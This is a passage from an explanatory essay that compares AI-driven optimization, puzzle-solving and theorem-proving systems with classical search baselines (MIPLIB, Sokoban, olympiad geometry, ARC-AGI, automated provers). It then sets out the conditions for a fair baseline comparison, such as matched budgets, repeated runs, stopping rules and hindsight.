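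Ferreira and colleagues did not count the time the language models spent generating proposals, which favours the agents. But Frank Hutter, one of the senior authors, co-developed SMAC and has long worked on classical tuning, which might favour the classical methods. In the stencil experiment described earlier, most of the gain came from freedom to rewrite the code. In this study, the agent with that freedom only matched a classical method limited to 14 settings, perhaps because Karpathy's code was already good.

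### One agent on open problems

The results on MIPLIB later in 2026 were very different. In *GPT 6.2 Astra is superhuman in mathematical optimization*, Rybin (2026), who works at AutoKernel, gave GPT-6.2 Astra thirty open problems, meaning problems for which nobody had proved a solution optimal. Ten came from MIPLIB, ten from a library of quadratic problems, and ten from a library of semidefinite problems, which involve constraints on whole matrices. Astra fully solved all ten semidefinite problems and greatly improved the known limits on a set of nonlinear problems.

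One agent worked on each problem, for 30 minutes on average. Its instructions were to find and prove the best possible upper and lower bounds, and to design specialized algorithms to do so. Astra combined its own heuristics, tree searches and mathematical proofs with calls to open-source solvers for smaller pieces of the problem.

Radar Digital's *GPT-6.2 Astra solves mathematical optimization challenges* (2026) lists the outcomes of an initial series of five MIPLIB problems:

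| Problem | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|
| assign1-10-4 | Proved a solution optimal | 11 minutes |
| bppc6-06 | Proved a solution optimal | 20 minutes |
| bab3 | Proved a solution optimal | 34 minutes |
| momentum3 | Found a better solution and a tighter limit | 150 minutes |
| comp12-2idx | No improvement | 150 minutes |

The bab3 problem, which plans vehicle routes for teams of workers, has 393,800 variables. On bppc6-06, a packing problem where lower values are better, Gurobi found a solution with a value of 208 in December 2019, after about 11 hours on 48 processor threads. Nobody had proved that a lower value was impossible until Astra did so in 20 minutes. Astra did not have to find the solution itself, because the figure of 208 was public and it could search the internet. Finding a solution and proving it optimal can be very different tasks, as the van example shows.

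According to Rybin, Anthropic had reported similar results on MIPLIB two weeks earlier, using 300 agents running its model Claude Fable 5.2. Rybin's experiment shows that one agent and a short time limit can be enough.

### What the classical solvers were allowed

Rybin compares Astra's results with the libraries' own records, which were set with no fixed limit on time or hardware. For MIPLIB, this record covers nine years of attempts with commercial solvers and specially designed algorithms. Astra's result is impressive because the older methods had far more time. But the text of Rybin's note describes no run in which a current solver had the same half hour on the same problems, and such a run would be useful for three reasons.

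Rybin tested Astra on open problems from MIPLIB. Classical solvers have failed on all of these, so their success rate on this sample had to be zero. The sample doesn't show how Astra would do on the many problems that Gurobi solves in seconds. Rybin's claim that Astra outperforms all human-designed software is therefore well supported for open problems but untested for ordinary ones.

Some of the old records may also be easy to beat. MIPLIB's change log lists many improved solutions to its unsolved problems since 2017. Local-MIP's *MIPLIB Benchmark Records* reports ten new best solutions to open problems from a solver that uses local search. Classical methods are also still getting better. In a 2026 competition, a program from ZIB, a research institute in Berlin, found valid solutions to 47 of 50 test problems, compared with 44 for Gurobi's default mode (ZIB 2026). The program runs conventional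 heuristics on ordinary and graphics processors. Finding a better solution doesn't prove that it is optimal, which is harder, but a record from 2019 doesn't show what classical software can do in 2026.

The third is internet access. Rybin notes that in a few cases the optimal solution had already appeared in the literature, though the benchmark websites did not list it.

Gurobi must also handle any problem a customer brings, while Astra wrote a separate algorithm for each problem and could exploit that problem's particular features. The closest human equivalent is a specialist who spends days or weeks on one problem, which few would do for every problem in a test library. The practical advance may be that this tailored work now takes half an hour.

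Rybin also asked Astra to optimize an image-recognition network with 4.6 million parameters, describing the task as finding bounds on a mathematical function. Astra reduced the function's value and fitted the training images perfectly, without the usual training methods or a graphics processor. But the network recognized only 70% of new images, compared with 85% for a normally trained one. The function did not measure accuracy on new images, which is what a user of the network would care about.

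### When the model writes the solver

When a neural network produces a program that contains no network, the usual baseline of search without a neural network is no longer useful. The useful comparison is between that program and the best human-written solver, under equal conditions, including how much effort went into each.

Sokoban, a puzzle game in which a worker pushes boxes onto goal squares and can never pull them, is a good test case. *Introducing the World's Strongest Sokoban Solver* (Healey, 2026) describes a solver that Claude agents wrote in two weeks. Healey set the aims but wrote none of the code, and told the agents not to use machine learning, read the code of rival solvers, or store answers to particular levels.

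The finished program is an enumerative search. It considers only pushes, since walking does not move any boxes, and it treats two positions as the same if the boxes are on the same squares and the worker can reach the same area. In one small example, 56 sequences of three pushes lead to only 12 distinct positions. The program also discards unsolvable positions, such as one with a box stuck in a corner away from any goal. Ullrich and Hack used the same combination of removing duplicates and dead ends to find sorting programs.

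The agents tested one idea at a time against the current best version. A verifier they could not edit replayed every solution move by move. Each new rule for discarding positions also had to keep every one of 2,632 known solutions. This check caught two faulty rules.

Healey compared the new solver with Festival, the leading rival solver, on the same hardware. With ten minutes per level, the new solver solved 10 more of the 3,272 levels in one standard collection and 18 more of the 10,043 in another. It solved 24 levels that no program had solved before, and was about 3.2 times as fast overall on levels that other solvers could also solve. Its lead in levels solved is well under 1% in both collections, and the agents had used the same collections to measure their progress, which could account for some of the lead. This doesn't cast doubt on the 24 new solutions, because the verifier confirmed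 each one.

The work took about 430 agents, 15,000 processor-hours and model use that would have cost about $3,500 at list prices. Healey's comparison with Festival shows that the agents could reach the top of a specialized field from scratch, using techniques that people could in principle have combined themselves. The comparison covers only performance, so it does not measure how much human work the agents replaced.

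Google DeepMind has done a more controlled comparison of this kind. Li, Schultz and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models*, used AlphaEvolve to write tree-search programs that can play many different games. A program's success depends both on its search procedure and on its knowledge of a particular game, such as which moves tend to be good. To measure the search procedure alone, they paired the same game knowledge with both the new procedure and a standard one, and calculated

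amplification = (new result − standard result) / (best possible result − standard result).

If the best possible result is 1, and the standard procedure averages 0.2 while the new one averages 0.6, the amplification is 0.4/0.8, or 0.5. This means the new procedure has closed half the gap between the standard procedure and the best possible result, an improvement that good game knowledge cannot explain.

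Li and colleagues then tested the evolved procedures against 15 established tree-search methods in more than 400 environments, with a controlled computing budget. The procedures from separate evolutionary runs beat most of the established methods. The one the researchers singled out as most consistent ranked first in all four groups of tests, though choosing it from several runs gives it some advantage. The results support the claim that the language model improved on human designs for this type of program, since all the methods used for comparison are standard tree searches.

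Comparisons that include human effort are rarer. Azam's *Fable 5 vs. GPT-5.6 Sol on an NP-Hard Problem* uses a fibre-network design problem from a student hackathon, for which Azam had once spent a week writing a C++ solver. Claude Fable 5 produced the best solution overall and did so consistently. Azam describes the problem as unpublished, which makes a memorized answer unlikely, although Azam had already discussed the benchmark in an earlier article.

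## How far does search without a network get on proofs and reasoning tests?

Search without a network gets furthest in olympiad geometry, where one such program solved 28 of 30 problems and DeepMind's AlphaGeometry solved 24 of the same 30. On the ARC puzzles, a test of abstract reasoning, brute force did well on the first version and then fell far behind. Automated provers have settled a few famous mathematical questions and millions of small ones. But they have not proved anything comparable to the theorems that AI systems proved in autumn 2026, such as the Riemann hypothesis, and they probably could not.

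### AlphaGeometry and Wu's method

If two sides AB and AC of a triangle are equal, so are the angles at B and C. One standard proof adds a point that the problem does not mention, the midpoint D of BC. Triangles ABD and ACD then have three pairs of equal sides, so their angles match. Olympiad problems often need such extra points, and there are infinitely many points to choose from.

AlphaGeometry (January 2024) combines a symbolic engine, which contains no neural network, with a language model trained on 100 million synthetic proofs. The engine applies a fixed list of geometric rules to the known facts and uses linear equations to work out relations between angles, ratios and distances, repeating both steps until it finds nothing new. If it has not reached the goal, the language model suggests an extra point and the engine starts again. The standard test is a set of 30 problems from the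 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the leading contest for school students. AlphaGeometry's reported score is 25.

They also reported that *Wu's method*, a purely algebraic technique from the 1970s, solved ten problems. The method gives each point coordinates and turns the problem into equations. For example, it can prove that the lines from the two ends of a circle's diameter to any other point on the circle meet at a right angle. If the circle has radius 1 and center (0, 0), the ends of a diameter can be placed at (−1, 0) and (1, 0). Another point (x, y) is on the circle if x² + y² − 1 = 0. The lines from (x, y) to the two ends are perpendicular if (x + 1)(x − 1) + y² = 0, which multiplies out to the same equation. In harder problems, the method eliminates one coordinate after another by dividing polynomials, and the theorem holds if the final remainder is zero.

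Sinha, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *Wu's Method can Boost Symbolic AI to Rival Silver Medalists*, reran Wu's method on an ordinary laptop and solved 15 of the 30 problems, including two that AlphaGeometry had missed. It solved 14 of the 15 in under five seconds each. They could not enter four of the other problems in the software, so the method solved 15 of the 26 it could attempt. They also ran it alongside AlphaGeometry's symbolic engine, stopping as soon as either succeeded, and this combination solved 21 of the 30.

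The method ran out of memory within five minutes on problems it could not solve quickly. *Proposing and solving olympiad geometry with guided tree search* (2024) adds that the method's algebraic proofs are of limited interest to human readers, whereas people can follow AlphaGeometry's proofs step by step.

### Extra points without a language model

The language model in AlphaGeometry chooses extra points, so the closest baseline keeps the deduction engine and chooses the points some other way. AlphaGeometry's developers tried fixed rules, such as adding the midpoint of AD if M and N are the midpoints of AB and CD. The system solved 18 problems with these rules, which made the language model look essential.

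Duan, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Geometry Solving with Efficient Heuristic Auxiliary Constructions*, found that much simpler baselines do better. Their engine solved 15 problems with no extra points and 25 with random ones. Their full system, HAGeo, draws the figure numerically and looks for coincidences, such as three lines meeting at one point or a midpoint lying on a circle. There is probably a theorem behind such a coincidence, so HAGeo treats that point as a candidate extra point. It picks several candidates at random, runs the engine, and tries again up to 4,096 times. This solved 28 problems on ordinary processors.

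| Method | Neural network | Solved, out of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Wu's method, as AlphaGeometry's developers ran it | No | 10 |
| Wu's method, as Sinha and colleagues ran it | No | 15 |
| Duan and colleagues' engine alone | No | 15 |
| AlphaGeometry's engine with fixed rules for extra points | No | 18 |
| Wu's method and AlphaGeometry's engine | No | 21 |
| *Average silver medallist* | | 22.9 |
| AlphaGeometry | Yes | 24 |
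| Duan and colleagues' engine with random extra points | No | 25 |
| *Average gold medallist* | | 25.9 |
| HAGeo | No | 28 |
| AlphaGeometry 2 | Yes | 30 |

AlphaGeometry's score is 24 instead of 25 because Duan and colleagues found that one of its published proofs assumes, without proving it, that three points lie on a line. A symbolic engine's proofs can be wrong if its rules are, so they had an IMO gold medallist check HAGeo's proofs by hand.

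Part of HAGeo's lead must come from its engine, which Duan and colleagues also rebuilt. Theirs takes 1.75 seconds per problem on average, compared with 42.77 for AlphaGeometry's, and it can reason about two constructions that turn out to give the same point. These results therefore do not show that a random point is as good as one from the language model. Duan and colleagues did not pair AlphaGeometry's language model with the faster engine, which would have shown what the model's suggestions add.

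Thirty problems are also too few to tell good systems apart, and most of these are fairly easy by olympiad standards. Duan and colleagues therefore collected 409 problems that users of a mathematics platform had rated from 1 to 7 for difficulty. They gave the two other methods 2,048 attempts per problem and AlphaGeometry about as many engine runs.

| Difficulty | Problems | AlphaGeometry | Random points | HAGeo |
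|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 3 | 161 | 118 | 127 | 141 |
| 3 to 4 | 112 | 44 | 62 | 87 |
| 4 to 5 | 71 | 13 | 13 | 29 |
| 5 and above | 65 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| All | 409 | 177 | 204 | 263 |

Choosing points at random beat AlphaGeometry only on the easier problems. Of the 136 problems rated difficulty 4 or higher, each solved 15, while HAGeo solved 35. So a good rule for choosing points matters most on hard problems, and people can write one without training a network. HAGeo still failed on about nine in ten of the hardest problems.

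Later neural systems have moved ahead again. *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2* (2025) reports that DeepMind's second version solved 84% of all IMO geometry problems from 2000 to 2024, compared with 54% for the first. DeepMind improved both the engine and the language models, so this comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from the neural network either.

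Geometry is only one of the IMO's four subjects, and neither Wu's method nor HAGeo applies to the other three. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) reports that AlphaGeometry 2 and AlphaProof, a DeepMind system for formal proofs, together finished one point short of a gold medal in 2024. In 2025, models from Google and OpenAI that write proofs in ordinary language reached gold, each earning full marks on five problems.

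### Brute force on the ARC puzzles

François Chollet introduced the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1, in 2019 to test reasoning that does not depend on knowledge. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, usually two to five. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. In one easy puzzle, the rule is to put yellow cells at the corners of every red cell and orange cells at the sides of every blue cell.

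A computer can search for such rules. Icecuber, the program that won the first public contest in 2020, has 42 hand-written functions for changing grids, with 142 variants in total. According to *Neural networks for abstraction and reasoning* (2024), it tries chains of up to four variants, roughly 400 million at the longest length, and looks for one that reproduces the examples. It solved about 20% of the hidden puzzles. The runner-up applied a genetic algorithm to 50 hand-written operations. *The ConceptARC Benchmark* (2023) reports that the two programs combined reached about 31%, which was still the record three years later.

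*ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) reports that the 2020 contest entries together solved 49% of the hidden puzzles, mostly by variations of brute-force search. This figure counts a puzzle as solved if any of more than 900 teams solved it, and no single program came near it. The combined score is close to what the first successful neural systems achieved. *ARC Prize 2024* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2024) reports that the record rose from 33% to 55.5% in a single year, helped by networks that retrain briefly on each puzzle. In late 2024 a preview of OpenAI's o3 scored 76% at an estimated $200 per puzzle and 88% at about $20,000 per puzzle, which brute-force search had not matched.

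Chollet's group concluded that almost half of ARC-AGI-1 rewarded computing power more than reasoning, and designed ARC-AGI-2 to resist brute force. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the contests, removed from the evaluation sets every puzzle that an entry in the 2020 contest had solved. Icecuber scored 17.0% on a hidden set from ARC-AGI-1 and 1.6% on a comparable one from ARC-AGI-2. This low score is unsurprising, because the foundation had discarded the puzzles that programs like Icecuber could solve. But the new puzzles were harder for networks too, and the score of the released version of o3 fell from 53% to 3%.

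### What a better search adds

In *Ceci n'est pas une pipe*, Favole, Squillero and colleagues (2026) test how far a more refined search can go without a network. Each candidate in their evolutionary program has three parts: a way of dividing the grid into objects, a list of rules for changing the objects, and a way of drawing the result. The program evolves the division along with the rules, because a shape is easy to move when treated as one object but may need several rules when treated as separate cells. Candidates get partial credit for the right number of objects and for correct colours, shapes and positions.

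With about an hour per puzzle, the full program solved 110 of the 400 public evaluation puzzles from ARC-AGI-1, or 27.5%. In shorter runs on the 400 training puzzles, it solved 184, compared with 153 for a version that gave no partial credit for imperfectly reproduced examples and 107 for random search.

On ARC-AGI-2 the program solved 3 of 120 evaluation puzzles. When Favole and colleagues raised the time per puzzle from 14 to 64 minutes, it could reproduce the examples of 10 puzzles instead of 7, but it still solved only 3. They had also extended its list of operations after studying another set of puzzles. This raised its ARC-AGI-1 score from 73 to 110 but left its ARC-AGI-2 score unchanged.

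A search program can check its candidate solutions to an ARC puzzle against the examples, but not against the answer. Several candidates, each a list of rules, may fit the examples but disagree about the new grid, and these accidental fits are more common among longer lists. On the ARC-AGI-1 training puzzles, 95% of the one-rule programs that fitted the examples also gave the right answer, compared with 47% of those with four or more rules. Favole and colleagues point out that harder puzzles also tend to need longer programs, so length may not be the whole cause. But ARC-AGI-2 puzzles typically combine several rules, so they need the longer programs for which this search is least reliable.

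The 2026 contest allows a reasonably fair comparison on ARC-AGI-2, because all entries run offline under strict limits on time and hardware. Favole's program, which uses evolutionary search with hand-written operations, scored 2.5%, far below the leading entries. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that four teams passed 85% and that the winner reached 91.25%. Faisal credits symbolic reasoning as well as systems that adapt to each puzzle, so neural networks may not account for the whole gap.

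### Exploring games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 replaces the puzzles with small games. The player sees a 64 × 64 grid and has a few controls, but gets no instructions or stated goal. In a 2025 preview of six games, systematic exploration beat a language model. *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (Rudakov, Shock and Cowley, 2025) describes a program that records each screen it reaches and each action it has tried there. It tests the actions that look most promising, such as clicking on a distinctive shape, then takes the shortest known route to a screen with untested actions.

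With 4,000 actions per game, this program solved 10 levels across the three private games, random play solved 6, and an agent using OpenAI's GPT-4.1 solved 5. In runs of up to eight hours, the program solved a median of 30 of the 52 levels across all six games. It failed on levels with too many possible screens to explore.

The final benchmark scores this kind of exploration very low. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) divides the number of actions a good human player needs on a level by the number the system uses, then squares the result. Only moves in the game count as actions, so computation between moves doesn't lower the score. If a person needs 10 actions and a program uses 100, the program scores 1% for that level, though official runs stop after five times the human number of actions. The foundation also tested the levels with random play and aimed to exclude any that random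 play would solve more than once in 10,000 tries, with possible exceptions for easy opening levels.

Language models at first did no better under these rules, but their scores then rose within months.

| Date (2026) | Best model reported | Standard setup | Setup adapted to the model's provider |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

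The September figure for the standard setup comes from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the foundation's 70.3% for November in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). The same model gains about 30 points from a different setup, so how a model is connected to the game matters. In the March tests, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% on a variant of one game with no added software and 97.1% with purpose-built tools, but on another game it scored 0% both ways.

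However, changes to the setup can't explain most of the rise since March, because GPT-6 Astra passed 60% without an adapted setup. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, quotes the foundation's finding that the model writes a compact symbolic description of each game, including the positions of the parts and the effect of each control. With such a description, a player can plan without using moves. The exploration program must take an action to learn its effect, and it learns nothing about screens it has not reached.

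### What solvers and provers have settled alone

A SAT solver can prove a theorem that can be reduced to a finite number of cases. The 2016 proof about colouring whole numbers, described earlier, is the best-known example. The solver found a valid colouring of the numbers up to 7,824 and proved that none exists for the numbers up to 7,825. The computation took about two days on 800 processor cores, and the full proof fills almost 200 terabytes.

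Checking one finite case was enough because the answer was no. Any valid colouring of all whole numbers would include a valid colouring of the first 7,825, and none exists. If the answer had been yes, colouring longer and longer stretches would never have proved it.

*Automated theorem provers* can handle infinitely many cases because they work with statements instead of examples. They start from axioms and derive consequences by fixed rules until they reach the statement they are trying to prove. In 1996 EQP, a program William McCune wrote at Argonne National Laboratory, proved the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem that had been open for about 60 years.

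The largest recent test of such tools is the Equational Theories Project, which Terence Tao started in 2024. It considered 4,694 simple laws that an operation ∘ on pairs of things might obey, such as x∘y = y∘x, and asked for each of the 22,028,942 ordered pairs of different laws whether the first implies the second. Many of these questions can be settled with a small table of values for ∘. For example, x∘y = y∘x does not imply (x∘y)∘z = x∘(y∘z). Suppose 1∘1 = 0 and every other pair of 0s and 1s gives 1. The order of the inputs doesn't matter, but (0∘0)∘1 = 1∘1 = 0, while 0∘(0∘1) = 0∘1 = 1.

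Searches through small tables, simple rewriting rules and automated provers settled all but a tiny fraction of the questions. Language models, which were much weaker in 2024, played only a secondary part. The remaining cases needed people, partly because some implications hold for every finite table and fail only for an infinite one. No search through finite tables can find such a counterexample, so people had to invent ways to build infinite ones. Functions can also behave differently on finite and infinite sets. If a function from a finite set to itself gives different outputs for different inputs, it must reach every member of the set. Adding 1 to each of the numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on also gives different outputs for different inputs, but it never produces 0.

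### The proofs of autumn 2026

Researchers proved the Riemann hypothesis with AI in November 2026. The hypothesis is that the zeros of a certain function, the inputs at which it equals 0, all lie on one line, apart from some well-understood exceptions. This limits how unevenly the prime numbers can be spread. Computers had already checked more than ten trillion zeros and found them all on the line. Checking zeros could have refuted the hypothesis by finding one off the line, but it could never have proved it, because there are infinitely many.

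On 23 November, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, as the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson recounts in the post *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*. The proofs concern the *permanent*, a number calculated from a square grid of numbers. For a 2×2 grid with rows a, b and c, d, it is ad + bc. The proofs show that, as grids grow, no method can calculate the permanent with only polynomially many additions and multiplications. A search could in principle try every short method for 3×3 grids, but that would not prove the theorem, which covers every method for grids of every size.

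The matrix schemes described earlier give upper limits on the work needed, but they don't prove that no better method exists for large matrices. OpenAI proved matching upper and lower limits of 9/4 on the exponent of matrix multiplication. Maier dates the upper limit to 2 October and the lower to 24 November. Under the lower limit, multiplying two n×n matrices always takes at least n^(9/4)/2 multiplications or divisions. For n = 1,000 that is about 2.8 million, close to the 2.5 million from an older limit of about 2.5n². For n = 1,000,000 the new limit is about six times the old one, and the ratio grows with n.

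The proof is 111 pages long. It assumes that some algorithm beats 9/4 and uses that algorithm to repeatedly compress a network that tests whether all the words in a list are different. A separate result shows that such networks cannot be made that small, so the algorithm cannot exist. The original question does not involve lists of words. The argument also introduces new objects called sphere tensors and assigns tensors a "price" that behaves like a distance.

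Rafael Pass has already given an independent proof of the earlier upper limit, and Shpilka (2026) explains the original argument for other specialists in *Exposition of OpenAI's Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)*. The proof of the lower limit has a version in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step.

A startup called Physical Superintelligence used an internal Claude model to prove a conjecture that Aaronson and Andris Ambainis had posed in 2009. The proof rules out one possible kind of advantage for quantum computers on yes-or-no questions about random data. In *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* (Aaronson, 2026), Aaronson says people would very likely have proved it given some more years. The startup used its own software around the model, and Aaronson does not know how much that software contributed.

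### Why a conventional search has nothing comparable

The number of possible proofs, like the number of possible programs, grows quickly with length. If every step offers ten plausible moves, a computer can try all ten billion sequences of ten steps, but it can't try all 10¹⁰⁰⁰ sequences of a thousand steps. If someone supplied 100 intermediate statements, each ten steps from the next, the whole proof would take at most a trillion tries. The hard part is finding those statements, and many of them need concepts that don't appear in the question. A conventional prover can only combine the concepts it starts with, so it would be very unlikely to connect matrix multiplication with lists of distinct words.

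The searches that worked in earlier cases also had a score that measured their progress. Ullrich and Hack's sorting search counted the arrangements that remained, and the random walks on matrix schemes counted multiplications. An unfinished proof has no comparable score. Lean can confirm that each step is valid, but not that it leads towards the goal, and a promising partial proof may look just like a dead end. A trained network can at least estimate which lines of argument resemble ones that have worked. HAGeo didn't need such estimates, because its engine takes a couple of seconds on average and a solution usually needs only a few extra points.

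The user's formulation of the problem also explains less of OpenAI's results than of AlphaEvolve's, because AlphaEvolve's users supply a starting program and a verifier. In *New Math from OpenAI* (2026), Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI's model received about 4,000 open problems, mostly with a single prompt each, before the company published its results in October.

Neither Maier nor Aaronson mentions a run without a network on the theorems they describe. For any theorem stated in Lean, it would be simple to give the statement to conventional proof software with the same computing budget as the AI system. The software would almost certainly fail, for the reasons above, but running it would be better evidence than this prediction. For the Aaronson–Ambainis proof, running the same Claude model without the startup's software would be a more informative test.

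Conventional search may be more useful once a proof exists. One of OpenAI's October papers showed that computers can multiply two n-digit numbers in slightly fewer than n log n steps, by reducing the power of log n from 1 to 1 − δ. At first δ was about 1.6 × 10⁻⁵⁵. By 11 October the human-verified value was about 0.0015, according to Big O Speedrun, a website that tracks such limits. The first proof gave others a number to improve, which let them measure partial progress. Ordinary numerical optimization can help at that stage because part of the task is choosing the best constants within a known argument.

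## What makes a comparison with a baseline fair?

In a fair comparison, the AI system and the baseline get the same formulation, verifier, budget and amount of tuning. Both run several times and stop by a rule stated in advance. Few published comparisons meet all these conditions, and the bias can favor either side. People who announce a new AI method often choose a weak baseline, while those who publish a baseline after a headline result have the advantage of knowing that someone has reached the target.

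### The same problem and the same verifier

Two methods work on the same problem only if they are given the same full formulation and the same hints. ShinkaEvolve's circle-packing runs with and without expert advice showed that hints matter a great deal.

In *neural architecture search*, a program looks for the best layout of a neural network. Lindauer and Hutter (2019) note in *Best Practices for Scientific Research on Neural Architecture Search* that on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images, better training techniques together raised accuracy by 3%, while choosing the best layout raised it by less than 1%. So if two papers train their networks differently, their accuracies are weak evidence of which search was better. Lindauer and Hutter want every comparison to use a shared benchmark that fixes the images, the search space and the training code.

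### Matched budgets and repeated tries

A search with a reliable verifier can fail many times and still succeed, because it only has to keep its best answer. If each try succeeds with probability p, and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in N tries is

1 − (1 − p)^N.

A method that succeeds on 1% of independent tries has a 9.6% chance of succeeding at least once in 10 tries, 63.4% in 100 and 99.3% in 500. An AI system with 500 tries would almost certainly succeed and a baseline with 10 would probably fail, even if they were equally good on each try. A few failures are also weak evidence against a baseline, because a method that succeeds on 26% of its tries will still fail ten times in a row about 5% of the time.

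Giving two methods the same number of tries doesn't make a comparison fair if one method's tries cost more. Suppose an AI system succeeds on 20% of its tries at $10 each, and a simple program succeeds on 1% at 20 cents each. The AI system is 20 times as likely to succeed on a single try. But $10 buys 50 tries of the simple program, which give it a 39.5% chance of succeeding at least once if the tries are independent.

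Researchers also have to decide which resource to match. Gideoni and colleagues matched money for mathematical problems, the number of evaluations for agent scaffolds, and time for machine learning competitions. Methods matched on one resource can differ widely in another. For the same $20, their baselines took one to three hours per mathematical problem and ShinkaEvolve took about ten, because a computer can run independent programs in parallel.

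*FrugalEvo* (2026) describes a code evolution system that uses a stronger language model to plan and a cheaper one to write the code. In the tests with OpenAI's models, the system and four rivals each got $2 per run on mathematical problems and $1 per run on the others. Equal budgets are reasonable here because the system is meant to save money. But the comparison also includes AlphaEvolve scores reported by DeepMind, whose budget is unknown.

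A budget should also cover the whole process. If a method runs k searches and then tests the best result from each, Lindauer and Hutter count k × (search time + testing time). Four six-hour searches, each followed by a two-hour test, take 32 hours in total, although a paper might report only the six hours of the most successful search.

Training a network is another cost that comparisons often leave out. McGreivy and Hakim (2024), in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, give a formula for the number of uses, N, at which a trained network pays for itself:

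data cost + training cost + N × t/s = N × t,

where t is the time the conventional program takes for one use and s is the network's speedup. If data and training take 500 hours, t is one hour and s is 10, each use saves 0.9 hours, so the network breaks even after about 556 uses. The same reasoning applies to AlphaChip's pre-training.

### Tuning, random seeds and the stopping rule

Most search methods have settings that someone must choose, and a poor choice can ruin a good method. Lindauer and Hutter note that DARTS, a popular architecture search method, can produce a leading result or a very poor one depending on its settings. They count tuning time as part of a method's running time and object to papers that report only a "limited amount" of tuning, because nobody can reproduce that. Equal tuning means giving both methods the same number of trial settings or tuning hours, preferably on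 problems outside the final test.

Most searches also use random numbers, so a second run can end differently if it uses a different *random seed*, the number that starts the random sequence. Researchers should therefore run each method several times and report the average and the spread as well as the best run. Gideoni and colleagues recommend also reporting how often one method beats the other, because the average can mislead. They imagine one program that always scores 20% and another that scores 12% nine times in ten and 100% the tenth time. The second has the higher average, 20.8%, but loses nine runs out of ten.

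Which program is better depends on the use. Someone with an exact verifier could run the erratic program ten times and have a 65% chance of at least one perfect score. The steady program is better for someone who has to rely on a single run.

Whether a system matches a baseline can depend on when its run stops. *CodeEvolve* (2025) describes an open-source system similar to AlphaEvolve, which its developers tested with several language models on packing 32 circles in a square. Three models beat AlphaEvolve's result of 2.93794 within the standard budget. OpenAI's small open model gpt-oss-20B fell short, but after 50 more rounds it reached 2.93957, the same value to five decimals that the global optimization solvers had found.

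Extending a run after a disappointing score is harmless if the aim is to find a good packing, but it makes a comparison unfair unless every method gets the same extension. Researchers can fix the stopping point beforehand, or they can plot the best score so far against the computing used, as Lindauer and Hutter advise, so that readers can compare the methods at any amount of computing.

### The hindsight objection

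The strongest objection to many of the baselines in earlier sections is that they came after the headline result. Their authors had three advantages.

Researchers who run a baseline after an AI result is published may already know that a better answer exists, as Ullrich and Hack did when they searched for shorter sorting programs. This knowledge affects how long they keep trying. If each try has a 1% chance of success, a researcher who gives up after 100 tries fails more than a third of the time, while one who knows the target is real and continues to 500 almost never fails.

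Researchers running a baseline could also tune their method to a single problem, and some could start from the published answer. The first random walks to reach 95 multiplications for 5×5 matrices started that way. If a baseline uses a language model, the answer may even be in the model's training data. Gideoni and colleagues avoided this by using models whose training data ended in January 2025, months before DeepMind published AlphaEvolve.

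Hindsight makes no difference to whether a result required a neural network, but it matters if the claim is that AI is better at finding new results, because a method that can match a known record might never have set it. AI developers also have some hindsight, since they usually know the previous record and may know how people reached it.

The most convincing of several possible corrections is to test both methods on new instances after their developers have stopped changing them. Organizers of machine learning competitions have done this for years. In the ChaLearn challenge of 2014–15, they ran each team's last submitted code on new datasets, with no chance to revise it. In the *AutoML Decathlon*, teams developed their methods on ten public tasks, and the organizers then tested them on ten private ones. For circle packing, a referee could randomly pick several numbers of circles that neither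 side had worked on. One-off problems, such as multiplying 4×4 matrices with as few multiplications as possible, can't be tested this way.

For one-off problems, it helps to count expert hours as well as computing. Suppose an AI system needed five hours of a mathematician's time and $1,000 of computing, while the baseline needed 120 hours of a specialist's time and $20 of computing. The baseline is 50 times cheaper if only computing is counted. If the experts' time is valued at $100 an hour, the baseline costs about $12,000 in total and the AI system costs $1,500. The AI system's hours should include the time its users spent formulating the problem, because the baseline may have copied that formulation.

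Another correction is to freeze the baseline before anyone knows the headline result. Using unmodified software comes close to this, which is one reason the packing results from standard solvers are persuasive, although people still wrote the mathematical formulations for those solvers after the headline result was known. A stricter version is the *registered report*, in which reviewers judge an experiment's plan before anyone runs it and the journal promises to publish whatever the outcome. If the baseline's authors started from a published answer, they can also rerun it without that answer and report both results.

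### How often do headline results use weak baselines?

The opposite objection is that people who announce an AI result choose the baseline they have to beat. McGreivy and Hakim of Princeton measured how often this leads to unfair comparisons in research that uses neural networks to solve the equations of fluid flow and related physics.

McGreivy and Hakim looked for every article up to April 2023 that compared the speed of a neural network with that of a standard numerical method, and found 82. Of these, 76 claimed that the network was faster, four that it was slower, and two reported mixed or similar results. They then checked the 76 claims of faster networks against two rules.

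The first rule is to compare the methods at equal accuracy or equal running time. A conventional solver calculates the flow on a grid of points, and a coarser grid is faster but less accurate. In two dimensions, halving the resolution and doubling the time step cuts the work to about an eighth. Many articles compared a rough but fast network with a solver on a very fine grid, when a coarse grid might have matched the network's accuracy in a fraction of the time.

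The second rule is to use an efficient conventional method for the problem. Some methods are orders of magnitude slower than others on the same equations, and choosing a good one takes expertise.

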